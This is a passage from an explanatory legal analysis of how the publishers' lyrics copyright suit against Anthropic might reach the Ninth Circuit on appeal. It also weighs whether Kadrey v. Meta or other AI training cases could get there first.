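A party can also appeal immediately when a judge grants or refuses an injunction. If the publishers won and Lee ordered Anthropic to stop using their lyrics, it could appeal that order without waiting for a jury to set damages.

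Without an injunction, the likely routes are these:

| Lee's ruling | Left for a jury | Likely route to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wins every claim | Nothing | Final judgment, soon after the ruling |
| Publishers win on infringement and fair use | Other defenses, willfulness, damages | By permission, or after trial |
| Training is fair, outputs infringe | Willfulness and damages for the outputs | By permission, or after trial |
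| She denies both motions | Most of the case | After trial |

An appeal by any route would be slow. The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* came about 19 months after the trial judge's ruling, even though he allowed an early appeal. If Lee ruled in February 2027 and the appeal took as long, the Ninth Circuit would decide in the fall of 2028.

### What the appeals court would decide

The Ninth Circuit wouldn't have to defer to Lee on whether the copying was fair use. If it reviewed a ruling she made without a trial, it would read the evidence as favorably as possible to the losing side. It could then reverse her and send the case back for a jury to resolve disputed facts, so an appeal might delay a trial without preventing it.

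After a trial, the appeals court would have to accept any jury finding that the evidence reasonably supported. A finding that Claude had cost the publishers no sales could therefore survive even if the court rejected Lee's view of dilution. Other plaintiffs would have to follow the legal rule but not that finding, so they could offer evidence about their own works.

A published Ninth Circuit decision would bind the California judges hearing cases against Google, Meta, Nvidia and Midjourney. It would also bind later Ninth Circuit panels, unless a larger group of the court's judges or the Supreme Court changed the rule. If the Ninth Circuit rejected the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Ross*, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take an AI training case.

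### Whether another training case will get there first

The suits against Meta are the most obvious rivals. When Chhabria refused the *Kadrey* authors' early appeal in July, he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of them. The remaining claims about uploading books are due for summary judgment in early 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Chhabria has postponed evidence on class certification until the named authors survive summary judgment. If they lose all their remaining claims, he could enter a final judgment that spring. Otherwise, the Entrepreneur Media trial in May could produce one first.

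Other judges in the district could also rule soon. In April, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) listed an October 30 hearing before Breyer in the language-model suit *Mosaic* and a December 4 deadline for the last briefs in the case against Nvidia. It also listed a February 17, 2027 hearing in the case against the image company Stability AI. Most of these schedules had already slipped at least once, so the order could change again.

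Lee's case could reach the Ninth Circuit first if she rules entirely for Anthropic early in 2027. The publishers would then have 30 days from the judgment to appeal. If she rules for the publishers or partly for each side, the Meta suits will probably reach it first unless she allows an early appeal.

A *Kadrey* appeal might still leave the main questions about lyrics unanswered. The Ninth Circuit could uphold Meta's victory because the authors had too little evidence of dilution, without deciding whether dilution counts as market harm. It also wouldn't have to consider a model that prints entire works, since Llama didn't do that in the tests.

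If the Ninth Circuit did decide in *Kadrey* whether dilution counts, Lee would have to follow that decision in any part of the lyrics case still before her. She can revise an earlier ruling until she enters final judgment, so the *Kadrey* decision could change who wins the lyrics case.
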